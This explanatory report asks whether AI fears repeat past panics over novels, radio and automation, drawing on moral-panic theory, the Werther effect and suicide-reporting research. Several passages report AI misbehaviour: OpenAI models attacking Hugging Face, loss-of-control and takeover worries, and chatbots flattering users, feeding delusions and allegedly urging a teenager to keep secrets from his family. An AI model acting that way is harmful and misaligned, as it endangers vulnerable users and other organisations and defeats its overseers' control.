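# Whether fears about AI repeat past panics over novels, radio, video games and automation

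## The argument that fears about AI repeat old panics

Public fears about artificial intelligence (AI) range from children confiding in chatbots to lost jobs to software that its makers can no longer switch off. One of the most common replies is that people once feared novels, the phonograph, the cinema, radio, video games and many labour-saving machines, and that most of those fears now look overdone, so the fear of AI will probably look overdone too. The vocabulary for this argument comes from sociology, above all the term *moral panic*, which means a surge of public concern that casts a group, an activity or a thing as a threat to society out of proportion to the harm it does. A *technopanic* is a moral panic about a new technology or medium.

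### The argument in autumn 2026

President Donald Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026. In July, AI models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published an essay asking for slower development. He wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the call the same weekend. The following Monday, Trump posted that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX". As ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he then suggested that the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax as well.

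Trump's precedents are political. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, adds the Russia investigation and the president's own impeachments to the list, and notes that allies in Silicon Valley were already making a similar argument. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". This claim is about who is behind the fear and does not depend on any history. The president's tone has softened since. In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI need careful management, but still opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

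The columnist Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, praises the "hoax" remark and calls what Trump was dismissing a moral panic, a term from sociology. Hammer's examples of earlier panics are the Salem witch trials and the lockdowns, school closures and mask mandates of the COVID-19 years, so here too the comparison is with public fear in general, not with novels or looms. Hammer nevertheless accepts that AI models should not tell a troubled teenager how to harm herself, and that some specific regulations are "desirable, even necessary".

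Two commentaries from 2026 compare AI with earlier technologies. Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute on 13 November, argues in the second half of its title that "History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse", and calls history "a helpful guide for what can often feel like unprecedented times". *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, Marie Boran's September column for an Irish technology site, gives a fuller list of past scares. It includes 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that would soon be in control, the "Frankenfood" scare over genetically modified crops, and "bicycle face", an affliction that Victorians expected women cyclists to develop. Boran predicts that in thirty years somebody will write a column about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s, but concedes that it is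 new for the loudest alarms to come from the people who build the technology rather than from outside moralists.

Others make the argument more narrowly or more gently. *Don't Panic* (Higgins, 2026), a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, applies it only to jobs. It notes that most people worked on farms a century and a half ago, and that modern methods did away with most of that labour without widespread unemployment following. *We've Been Here Before* (Strategy Unit, 2026), a blog post with no political agenda, starts with Socrates' complaint that writing would give people the appearance of knowledge without the substance. It goes on to the printing press, the telegraph and the telephone, but grants that Socrates "was not entirely wrong".

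### Where the idea of a moral panic comes from

The British sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the concept of moral panic its standard form in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). The book examines bank-holiday disturbances at English seaside resorts, beginning at Clacton over Easter 1964. They involved two youth groups, the Mods, who wore sharp clothes and rode scooters, and the Rockers, who wore leather and rode motorcycles. There were scuffles, some broken windows and a few wrecked beach huts, which the national press described in the language of riot and invasion. At later bank holidays, the crowds, police and reporters came to resorts such as Brighton and Margate expecting trouble, and to some extent their expectations produced it. Magistrates handed out stiff sentences, and Parliament passed a new law on malicious damage. The Mods and Rockers had become what Cohen called *folk devils*,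 the people a moral panic blames.

Cohen drew a sequence from this that almost every later writer on the subject quotes, including Thierer (2013) in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*. First, some condition, episode or group "emerges to become defined as a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media then present it in a stylised and stereotyped way. Editors, bishops and politicians take up moral positions, and accredited experts announce diagnoses and cures. People find or fall back on ways of coping. Finally, the panic either fades into folklore or has a lasting effect, such as a change in the law or in how the society sees itself. Cohen accepted that windows had been broken at Clacton, but he was interested in how out of proportion the reaction was to the damage.

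In *Moral Panics: The Social Construction of Deviance* (1994), Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the sequence into a test with five criteria. Early cinema is a convenient example because *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, by Grady and Castro, collects much of what film's critics said.

The first criterion is *concern*, a heightened worry that observers could measure in surveys, press coverage or official action. In 1907 the Danish minister of justice sent local police chiefs instructions about films "apt to corrupt their audience and especially the young people". The second is *hostility* towards the people blamed for the threat, which divides society into respectable people and a threatening "them". After a first visit to the cinema, a Methodist clergyman described the London working classes as "glorying in the detestable". The third is *consensus*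 among a large part of society, though not necessarily a majority, that the threat is real. French officials, a leading Salvationist in Britain, and American doctors and social workers all thought that films did harm, though for somewhat different reasons.

*Disproportionality* is the gap between the level of concern and the size of the harm. For example, American doctors and social workers blamed movie theatres for "a sort of dazed 'good-for-nothing' feeling" and loss of appetite. Sociologists disagree about this criterion more than the other four, because applying it requires knowing how big the harm really is. The last criterion is *volatility*, which means that panics start and end quickly. In 1916 the British Home Secretary, Herbert Samuel, attributed much of a rise in juvenile delinquency to "demoralising cinematograph films". In 1932, when he was Home Secretary again, Samuel told Parliament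 that the cinema on the whole prevented more crime than it caused. That reversal took sixteen years, longer than the panic over the Mods and Rockers took to fade.

### From moral panic to technopanic

Cohen's folk devils were people, but in 2008 the media scholar Alice Marwick described a variant, the technopanic, in which people blame the technology itself. Marwick was writing about fears that sexual predators were using the social network MySpace to find children. In Marwick's account, technopanics have three features. They focus on new forms of media, which by then meant computers. They treat young people's use of the medium as a sickness, whether that is hacking, file-sharing or playing violent games. And they lead to attempts to change what young people do, by controlling either them or the companies that make the product.

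The second and third marks fit some AI worries much better than others. Fear about teenagers and chatbots has all three marks, but fear that an AI system will act against its operators is not specifically about the young. Thierer, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, had already loosened the definition in 2013 by allowing that some technopanics concern privacy or security rather than children. He defines a technopanic by the effort to demonise a technology and then control it.

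Thierer's paper did most to turn the sociology into an argument about policy. It starts from a pattern of reasoning that the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton calls the fear appeal, which holds that you should not do something because it will bring about a situation that frightens you. Applied to violent video games, the argument is that children who play them will become violent, so we should not let children play them. Thierer objects that the evidence for the causal link may be weak, that other causes, such as a child's upbringing or state of mind, may explain the behaviour, and that many children see violent scenes without any ill effect. Even if some depictions influence some children, he argues, a ban does not follow, because parents and teachers have milder remedies. The fear of AI fits the same pattern. Losing control of a machine cleverer than its makers is frightening, and the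 argument is that this will happen if companies go on building stronger systems, so they should stop.

According to Thierer, fear appeals get their force from *threat inflation*, a term from foreign-policy studies. Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall use it there to mean attempts by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Thierer's examples from 2013 include talk of a "digital Pearl Harbor" in debates over cybersecurity.

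Why would alarm keep winning? Thierer offers six explanations:

- Generations differ, and older people distrust what the young take up.
- People are nostalgic and inclined to pessimism, with a streak of soft Luddism.
- Bad news sells, which suits journalists and campaigners and finds a willing audience.
- Special interests, including firms at war with their rivals, gain from fear of a competitor's product.
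- Academics and intellectuals look down on popular media.
- People tend to believe that media sway others more than themselves (psychologists call this the third-person effect), so they favour restrictions for other people's good.

None of the six refers to the merits of any particular technology, because they are meant to explain why an alarm arose whether or not it was justified.

In May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared, Grady and Castro applied this literature to *generative AI*, meaning systems that produce text, images or music on request. They were writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Their "tech panic cycle" has four stages, and they use recorded sound as an example. During the Trusting Beginnings stage, few people know about the invention and fear stays low, despite some early warnings. The *New York Times*, for example, warned in 1878 that with a phonograph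 in the house nobody would dare speak freely even among family. The stage ends at a "point of panic", which for recorded sound came around 1906, when the composer John Philip Sousa published his essay *The Menace of Mechanical Music*.

In the next stage, Rising Panic, the threatened industry leads the opposition, politicians repeat the fears, and newspapers compete to print the most lurid version. In 1930, the American Federation of Musicians asked the Federal Radio Commission to limit the playing of records on air. Newspapers in the 1920s ran headlines blaming jazz for suicide and murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro acknowledge that racial hostility to Black music also fed the alarm over jazz.

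The next stage is Deflating Fears. By 1942, recordings filled 55.9% of the music time on 796 American radio stations. That year the musicians' union banned its members from recording. A poll found that 73% of Americans wanted legal action against the union, which eventually dropped the ban in return for royalties. In the last stage, Moving On, people laugh at the old fear and the alarmists find a new one. Disco revived the worry about live musicians in the 1970s, but live music revenues in the United States are now far higher than they were then.

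Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the Rising Panic stage, short of the peak. They cited news from that spring that Italy's data protection authority had banned ChatGPT, European lawmakers were drafting special amendments for generative AI, and more than 25,000 people had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. They blamed the panic on elitism, industries under threat, the press and professional critics of technology, and pointed out that raising alarm can bring in money. For example, Open Philanthropy gave nearly $15 million between 2016 and 2020 to the nonprofit of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone.

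In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) list signs of panic in writing about AI: talk of godlike powers and end times, repeated references to *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about the downsides of those controls. Their first example is Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, which proposed that governments be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. They write that calling a response a technopanic does not mean the technology is harmless, and that many critics of AI have argued their case soberly.

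### The argument step by step

Columns and think-tank papers rarely lay the reasoning out in order. Put together from the works above, it goes like this:

1. Again and again, people have met a new medium or machine with alarm about grave harm.
2. In most of those cases the harm never came, or came on a much smaller scale than people had feared.
3. The alarm about AI resembles those earlier alarms, both in what people fear and in how the fear spreads.
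4. When a new case resembles a set of past cases, the way those cases turned out is a good guide to how the new one will turn out.
5. Therefore the alarm about AI is probably excessive too.

The catalogues of old scares support the first premise, and hardly anyone disputes it. The second premise is that those fears proved wrong. Higgins writes that fears for jobs have "usually" been misplaced. An opinion column in The Washington Times (2026) goes further, claiming that every innovation met the same concerns and that each "made life better for all of us", because people would not otherwise have adopted them.

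Thierer's six explanations and the four-stage cycle support the third premise. If the press, politicians and threatened trades produced the old alarms and the new one in the same way, the resemblance goes deeper than similar headlines. Boran cites a 1999 paper in *Science* in which George Gaskell of the London School of Economics found that the volume of media coverage, not the underlying risk, predicted public fear.

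The fourth premise usually goes unstated. Grady and Castro come closest to defending it, under the heading "This Time Is Not Different". They write that alarmists, when told of past failed predictions, often answer that the new technology is exceptional, yet make the same old claims about generative AI. Their example is the campaigner Tristan Harris, who said in the film *The Social Dilemma* that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, although newspapers of the time had accused bicycles of driving people insane.

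### Three conclusions people draw from it

"Probably excessive" can mean several things, and writers who share the premises part company here.

The boldest conclusion is that AI will not do the harm people fear. Boran draws it in forecasting that the villagers with their torches will all go home. Trump also draws it with his "hoax" claim, though he does not base that claim on the history of technology.

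A more modest conclusion is that the worry deserves less weight. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Véliz (2026) uses the example of a claim that there is more than a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by 2030. Véliz wants people to ask who is making the prediction, what that person stands to gain, and what data support the number, and then to recall how badly people have predicted disruptive technologies. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, similarly observes that the industry's scare stories tend to appear whenever AI has dropped out of the news and investors might be losing interest. This reasoning lowers the estimated risk but does not reduce it to zero, and someone who goes from 10% to 2% might well still want the government to act.

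The third conclusion is that regulation should wait, whatever the truth about the danger. Grady and Castro want lawmakers to hold off on any new rules for generative AI until the cycle reaches its final stage, because laws written in a panic will be bad laws. They accept that some of the old fears had merit. They say Sousa had a fair point about composers' rights in recordings of their work, and that in many cases the feared harm did not occur because society and markets adapted. Thierer's general position is similar. Where a concern is valid, Thierer prefers education, experiment and learning to cope over rules made in advance under the *precautionary principle*, the idea that a new technology should have to be shown to be safe before people may use it freely.

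It is possible to accept one of these conclusions and reject the others. Hammer calls the panic baseless but still wants some regulation now. Grady and Castro accept that generative AI brings real risks, including deepfakes, but want legislators to wait. Evidence that a particular AI harm is real would refute the first conclusion for that harm, but might not refute the other two.

### Which past cases AI belongs with

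Two terms from statistics help explain the argument. Suppose an automatic fire alarm goes off at a hotel. The officer on duty at the fire station knows only that, of the last hundred automatic alarms from hotels, five were fires and ninety-five were burnt toast or steam from a shower. Those hundred alarms are the *reference class*, the set of past cases with which one groups the new case. The *base rate* is the share of cases in the class that turned out a certain way, here the 5% that were fires. Before learning anything more, the officer should put the chance of a fire at about 5%. If the alarm had come from a fireworks factory, or if guests had also phoned to report smoke, the officer would have looked to a different set of past alarms and perhaps found a very different base rate.

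People who say that fears of AI repeat old panics are reasoning from a base rate, as the officer does. Their reference class is past alarms about new technology, and they think few of those alarms were justified. Higgins's phrase "usually misplaced" implies a low rate, and the *Washington Times* column puts the rate at zero.

The word "AI", however, covers at least three different things. It is a medium that people read, watch and talk to, and as with novels, radio and video games, the worries are about addiction, imitation, propaganda and the young. It is also a labour-saving machine, like the power loom and the tractor, and there the worry is *technological unemployment*, the loss of jobs to machines faster than new work appears. Finally, it is a system that can act. Unlike a novel or a loom, an AI agent can pursue a task through many steps by itself, as the OpenAI models that attacked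 Hugging Face did. The worry there is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them.

The usual lists of past panics include many precedents for fears about new media and machines, but few for fears about systems that act on their own. Boran gives two. One is the alarm over electronic computers in the 1940s, along with the radio talks in which the mathematician Alan Turing said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The other is "grey goo", a scenario from Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology in which tiny self-copying machines consume the living world. Britain's Royal Society examined that scenario and judged it too remote to concern regulators. In both cases people feared something that nobody had yet built. A parent uneasy about a chatbot and an engineer uneasy about an agent that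 has just broken into another company's servers are both worried about AI, but the history of the dime novel may be much more relevant to the parent's worry than to the engineer's.

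## Novels: fears of reading addiction and imitated suicide

In the second half of the eighteenth century, novel reading became a common pastime in Britain and the German states, and many educated people thought it was making readers ill, idle and immoral. The sociologist Frank Furedi, in History Today's *The Media’s First Moral Panic* (2015), lists their names for the condition, including reading addiction, reading fever, reading mania and reading lust. Vogorinčić (2008), in *The Novel-Reading Panic in 18th-Century in England*, finds all the main elements of a moral panic in the English reaction to novels. Most of the critics' predictions now look foolish, but their fear that a novel could lead readers to suicide has proved better founded, at least in a much narrower form. It is the closest precedent for the present worry about people who harm themselves after long conversations with a chatbot.

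### Who read, and who objected

The boom in reading was real. According to *The Reading Mania in Eighteenth-Century Germany* (Batts, 2003), the catalogues of the German book fairs listed 978 books in 1700, 28 of them literature, and 4,012 in 1800, 1,098 of them literature. Theology fell from 44% of the total to 6%. People also read differently. Earlier readers had reread a few books, above all the Bible. *Was There a Reading Revolution at the End of the Eighteenth Century?* (Wittmann, 1999) describes how readers now moved from one book to the next in search of fresh stimulation, reading in the street, at meals and even in the bath.

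Batts estimates that no more than 15 to 20% of Germans could read around 1800, and nine-tenths of the population lived in the countryside. Even so, a writer in the journal *The German Museum* complained in 1780 that people of every class were reading, and that in the bigger towns common soldiers on guard duty were sending out to the lending library for books. The complaints came from the middle classes, who also made up most of the reading public. They said that novels encouraged idleness, weakened parents' authority, and let men and women, and people of different ranks, mix too freely. Governments worried about the clubs where people shared books, because these also subscribed to political journals, and some states closed them down.

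In Britain, circulating libraries rented out novels by the volume, and their most important customers were professional and upper-middle-class families. According to *'This Pestiferous Reading'* (Kelly, 1985), hostility to novel-reading came largely from those same classes and peaked between about 1770 and 1830. *The Evils of Adultery and Prostitution* (1792) complained that "Many young girls, from morning to night, hang over this pestiferous reading". It partly blamed novels for an increase in prostitution, adultery and elopement, and claimed that people used to such light reading could no longer attend to a serious book.

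Others worried about addiction or about readers who confused fiction with life. In August 1821 a Liverpool magazine published what it called the true story of a young businessman who read so many novels that he went bankrupt. Two weeks later another contributor compared novels to strong drink. A farce that ran at London's Haymarket Theatre from 1789 showed the wives, children and servants of honest tradesmen trying to live like characters in romances.

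Kelly reads much of this moral criticism as social criticism. The popular novel dealt with love, rank and property, and critics traced it to the fiction of the French and Restoration courts. They feared that aristocratic vices would spread down the social scale to readers such as a tailor's daughter. Opinion began to soften only when Walter Scott's novels, which combined huge sales with conservative values, gave respectable readers something to approve of. Well before then, in 1797, a reader of the *Monthly Magazine* had mocked the critics by accusing them of "novellophobia".

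Nobody measured the effects of novel reading, so the critics' fears can't be checked against data. But novels kept spreading for two centuries without the general ruin the critics expected, and the usual complaint today is that people read too little. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) treats the episode as an early example of a cycle in which each new medium revives the same worries. Some of the smaller predictions may have been right, though. Reading love stories may well have made young women less willing to marry the men their fathers picked, but later generations stopped counting that as a harm.

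### *Werther* and the copycat suicides

The most famous case is Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, published in the autumn of 1774. Its hero falls in love with Lotte, who is engaged to another man, and eventually kills himself. The first version went through about thirty editions by 1790. Sauerland (2010) describes readers' responses in *Wertherfieber*. August Wilhelm Rehberg, later an official in Hanover, recalled spending four weeks in tears over the book at seventeen. Young men wore Werther's blue coat and yellow waistcoat. Admirers made pilgrimages to Wetzlar to sing around the grave of Karl Wilhelm Jerusalem, a young lawyer whose suicide had given Goethe part of the plot. When the grave disappeared in 1779, a nearby innkeeper built a mound in his garden, put an urn on top, and told customers it was Jerusalem's grave.

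Protestant theologians read the book as a defence of suicide. On 4 April 1775 Johann Melchior Goeze, a Hamburg pastor, asked readers to think how many young men might find themselves in Werther's position, and urged the authorities to keep watch on such writings. The theology faculty at Leipzig had already asked for a ban. The city council agreed, citing an increase in suicides, and prohibited both the novel and the Werther costume. Furedi notes that the ban formally remained in force until 1825 and that authorities in Italy and Denmark also banned the novel. Officials in Leipzig did not enforce the ban very strictly, however, and Sauerland adds that the book's publisher, also in Leipzig, went on printing copies for some time.

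Some deaths contributed to the alarm. In 1777 a Zurich newspaper reported that a seventeen-year-old in Kiel had killed himself with the novel on his table and left a note asking to be buried like Werther. Christel von Laßberg, a young woman in Weimar, died near Goethe's home in 1778, and people also linked her death to the book. Goethe wrote in his memoirs that some readers had thought they must turn poetry into reality.

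But the known cases are few, and most of the links are weak. Newspapers usually blamed the novel because a copy lay near the body or a suicide note mentioned it. A copy is weak evidence because the book was a bestseller, and many young people who killed themselves for other reasons would have had one too. Searches of digitised newspapers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland found eight cases that earlier writers had missed, but they span 1780 to 1903. The same newspapers carried many more articles about the "epidemic" than about any particular death, and by 1898 one Austrian paper was writing of thousands of victims.

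No reliable suicide statistics exist for the period, so nobody can say whether the rate rose after 1774. Furedi concludes that the stories of an epidemic were as fictional as Werther's own death. That goes a little too far, given the death of the boy in Kiel. Newspapers may also have kept quiet about other cases. One that reported the Kiel death claimed to know of more and said it was withholding them to spare the families. The evidence supports a handful of imitations, but how many more there were, if any, is unknown.

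### What later research measured

Two centuries later, in 1974, the American sociologist David Phillips coined the term "Werther effect" in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* and tested for it using newspaper stories. He looked at suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1968. For each one, he compared the number of suicides in the United States just afterwards with the average for the same month of the year before and the year after, which accounts for the season and any steady trend. The number was higher than expected after 26 of 33 stories and lower after seven. After Marilyn Monroe's death in August 1962, it was about 12% higher. The rise was larger when a story got more publicity and occurred mainly where newspapers had carried the story, two patterns that are hard to attribute to chance.

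A later reanalysis extended the data to 1977 and controlled for unemployment and war as well as season. It found a link between front-page suicide stories and later suicides only when the stories were about celebrities.

The best summary of the news research supports this. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, found 31 studies that compared suicides before and after media reports, and based their main results on the 20 with sounder methods. Suicides rose by 13% in the month or so after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, with a margin of error from 8 to 18%. When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. After general reporting of suicide, the change was 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

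The evidence is thinner for fiction, which was Goeze's concern. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same researchers, found only twelve usable studies. Just two of those on completed suicides were sound enough for the main analysis, and both concerned *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 Netflix series about the suicide of a seventeen-year-old girl. Together, they put suicides among young people 18% above the expected number after its release. For suicide attempts, the result was compatible with anything from a 16% fall to a doubling.

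There were also signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, and two of the reviewers had led the *13 Reasons Why* studies. So the case that fiction can lead to imitated suicide depends heavily on one television series. In 2020, Chen and colleagues compared publications about suicide with annual suicide rates and found no effect from novels.

The eighteenth-century critics had claimed that fiction corrupts readers in general. Only a much narrower claim has survived, which is that certain portrayals of suicide, above all news of a celebrity's suicide that details the method, lead a small number of additional people to kill themselves. This claim proved useful because editors could see from it what to change.

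Austria introduced guidelines for reporting suicide in 1987, and the World Health Organization published international ones in 2000. Under these guidelines, journalists should leave out the method, avoid romantic or sensational language, and say where readers can get help. They should also avoid reducing a suicide to a single cause, which is what people did when they blamed *Werther*. After *13 Reasons Why*, the WHO added advice for film and television, and Netflix cut the scene of the girl's death.

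*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled fifteen studies of guidelines for reporting on suicide, from eleven countries. The share of stories that left out the method rose by about a third. It is less clear whether the guidelines save lives. Only three studies measured suicides, and their combined estimate was a 3% fall, with a margin of error from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The largest fall was in Austria, mainly in regions where journalists had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines.

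### Chatbots, delusion and self-harm

The modern counterpart is the fear that a chatbot can draw someone into delusion or self-harm, and much of it has reached the public through lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that months of intimate conversation with one of the characters had drawn him away from ordinary life. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with their son for months and encouraged him to keep things from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than a hundred times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it.

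Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Four were over suicides, and the rest came from users who said ChatGPT had damaged their mental health, in some cases by feeding delusions. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided what had caused those deaths.

Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two attorneys general objected to any sale of its users' chats. In early December the company said that a buyer had won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the transfer would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. Companies fail for many reasons, so the bankruptcy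 is not evidence of how the chatbots affected users.

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis, partly because users can so easily feel that they are talking to a real person. By August 2025 Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, had seen a dozen patients that year who were hospitalized with psychosis that involved heavy chatbot use. Sakata did not think AI was the only cause, and mentioned lost jobs, drugs and earlier mood disorders. Østergaard and colleagues later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found a few dozen whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by strengthening delusions. The true number may be higher, since chatbot use appears in a record only if the subject came up and somebody wrote it down.

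The companies can see much more. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues classified 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026). They judged that about one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a belief in persecution.

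None of these figures shows how often a chatbot *causes* a crisis. Many people are already suicidal, and they use ChatGPT like everybody else. In the American government's 2023 household survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. The company's counts have the same problem as the copies of *Werther* found beside the dead. The counts lack the comparison Phillips made between the number of suicides after exposure and the number expected anyway.

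### How far the parallel goes

The resemblance to AI companions is close in some respects. Rehberg, who wept for four weeks, and a teenager who spent months with an invented companion were both absorbed in fictional characters. In both periods the public learned of the danger through a few terrible deaths, and the people at risk seem to be a small minority, many of them already unwell or in distress. If the history of the Werther effect is any guide, talk of an epidemic may well prove exaggerated while a narrower danger proves real. Average effects across all users could still look harmless, just as a 13% rise in suicides, though serious, would hardly show up in a survey of how newspaper readers feel.

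But every buyer of *Werther* got the same letters, and readers who took them as advice had to draw that conclusion themselves. A chatbot, by contrast, replies to what a particular person has just typed, at any hour and for as long as that person likes. It may also agree with someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on them.

Companies also train these systems partly on users' approval, which can reward agreement for its own sake. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after finding that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to give higher ratings to the conversations most likely to mislead them. The fear of novels offers no precedent for this mechanism, so we can infer little about its strength from the fact that most readers of *Werther* came to no harm.

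The same difference can also help the user. Unlike a printed book, a chatbot can respond to signs that a person is in danger by breaking off a story, giving the number of a crisis line and urging the person to call a friend. Its maker can also change how it behaves for everyone within days, as OpenAI did with the flattering update. Because the companies keep records of the conversations, researchers with access to them could compare what happens to similar people before and after such a change, which nobody in Leipzig could do in 1775.

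## Radio: addicted children, the invasion broadcast and propaganda

Americans owned about 6,000 radio sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. Their spread caused several alarms. Parents and doctors feared that crime serials were turning children into addicts, but that worry faded before anyone had properly tested it. In 1938 newspapers reported, mostly wrongly, that a play about Martians had terrified the nation. Many people also feared that whoever controlled the transmitters could use them to stir up hatred. That fear was the best supported by evidence, because studies of Nazi Germany and Rwanda have since found that some broadcasts did serious harm.

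### Crime serials and children's nerves

By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had a radio, and children in those homes listened for one to three hours a day. Orben collects some of the reactions. A writer in the *New York Times* wondered whether too much listening would make children ill, since the body needed "repose" and could not "be kept up at the jazz rate forever". Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, which educated parents, complained in 1935 that "no locks will keep this intruder out". Parents could refuse to pay for a cinema ticket, but radio was harder to control because it was already in the home.

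Gruenberg also called radio only the latest thing to invade the privacy of the home, and wrote that the cinema, the car, the telephone, sensational newspapers, comic strips and cheap paperbacks had made parents feel much the same. The observation that every new medium frightens parents is at least ninety years old.

In 1941, the American pediatrician Mary Preston published *Children's Reactions to Movie Horrors and Radio Crime*, a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and wrote that many took them in "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Preston also reported that children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous and fearful, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health.

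This comparison can't show whether radio and films caused the children's anxiety and poor sleep. An anxious child who sleeps badly may turn to the radio for company, and parents who pay little attention to bedtime may also pay little attention to what is on. Preston also counted films and radio together, so the effect of radio alone is unclear. In 1941 there was no agreed definition of addiction to a medium, and a diagnosis that applied to more than half of the children is hard to distinguish from strong enjoyment of the programmes.

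Experts on the other side had no better evidence. *Chills and thrills*, Paul Dennis's 1998 history of the dispute, shows that experts relied heavily on psychoanalytic ideas about emotion and catharsis. Those ideas could support either side, since a frightening story might overexcite a child or provide a safe outlet for fear. A December 1939 magazine item, *Horrors Appeal To Small Boys*, quotes a Dr Martin of the Australian Institute of Psychology, who had "lived on Deadwood Dicks" (cheap adventure stories) as a boy and thought radio thrillers did healthy children no harm at all. He made an exception for the odd disturbed listener and mentioned a recent murder case in Queensland. The evidence on *Werther* also pointed to little danger for most people and some danger for a few.

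The worry was already easing by 1949, when Josette Frank, Gruenberg's colleague at the Child Study Association, wrote a pamphlet for parents about radio, films and comics. Frank (1949) expected that "we shall probably accept these new developments, too", and learn to use them as people had learned to use books. She had worked on the *Superman* radio serial, so she was not entirely neutral. But her forecast was right about radio, and the crime serials soon moved to television, along with the complaints about them. Orben says many parents today would be delighted to find their children listening to radio drama.

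No study ever showed that the crime serials were harmless. People stopped worrying because they got used to radio and had something newer to worry about. The children of 1941 grew up without any obvious, widespread nervous problems, which is evidence against a large and lasting effect. But Preston may well have been right that the serials caused nightmares and lost sleep.

### The Martian invasion

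On the evening of 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion. Welles told much of the story through news bulletins that interrupted a programme of dance music. Listeners were used to real interruptions of this kind from that autumn's war scare in Europe, according to the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact" the next day. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s headline was "US Terrorized By Radio's 'Men From Mars'".

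Two years later the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story academic backing in *The Invasion from Mars*. He estimated that six million people had heard the play and about 1.2 million of them had been frightened. His audience figure was a compromise between the figure from a ratings survey and a much higher one from an opinion poll. In the poll, 28% of those who had heard the play said they had taken it for real news, and about 70% of those said it had frightened or disturbed them.

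Both steps are shaky. Pollsters surveyed people roughly six weeks after the broadcast, when they had read so much about it that some probably misremembered having listened. "Frightened or disturbed" also covers everything from a moment's unease to running into the street. Cantril's team also interviewed 135 people at length, but chose most of them because the play had upset them. The historian A. Brad Schwartz, whose book on the broadcast was reviewed in The Daily Beast, accuses Cantril of having "deliberately oversampled" frightened listeners and ignored survey data from people who knew that it was fiction. Interviews with frightened people can explain why they believed the bulletins, but can't be used to estimate how many such people there were.

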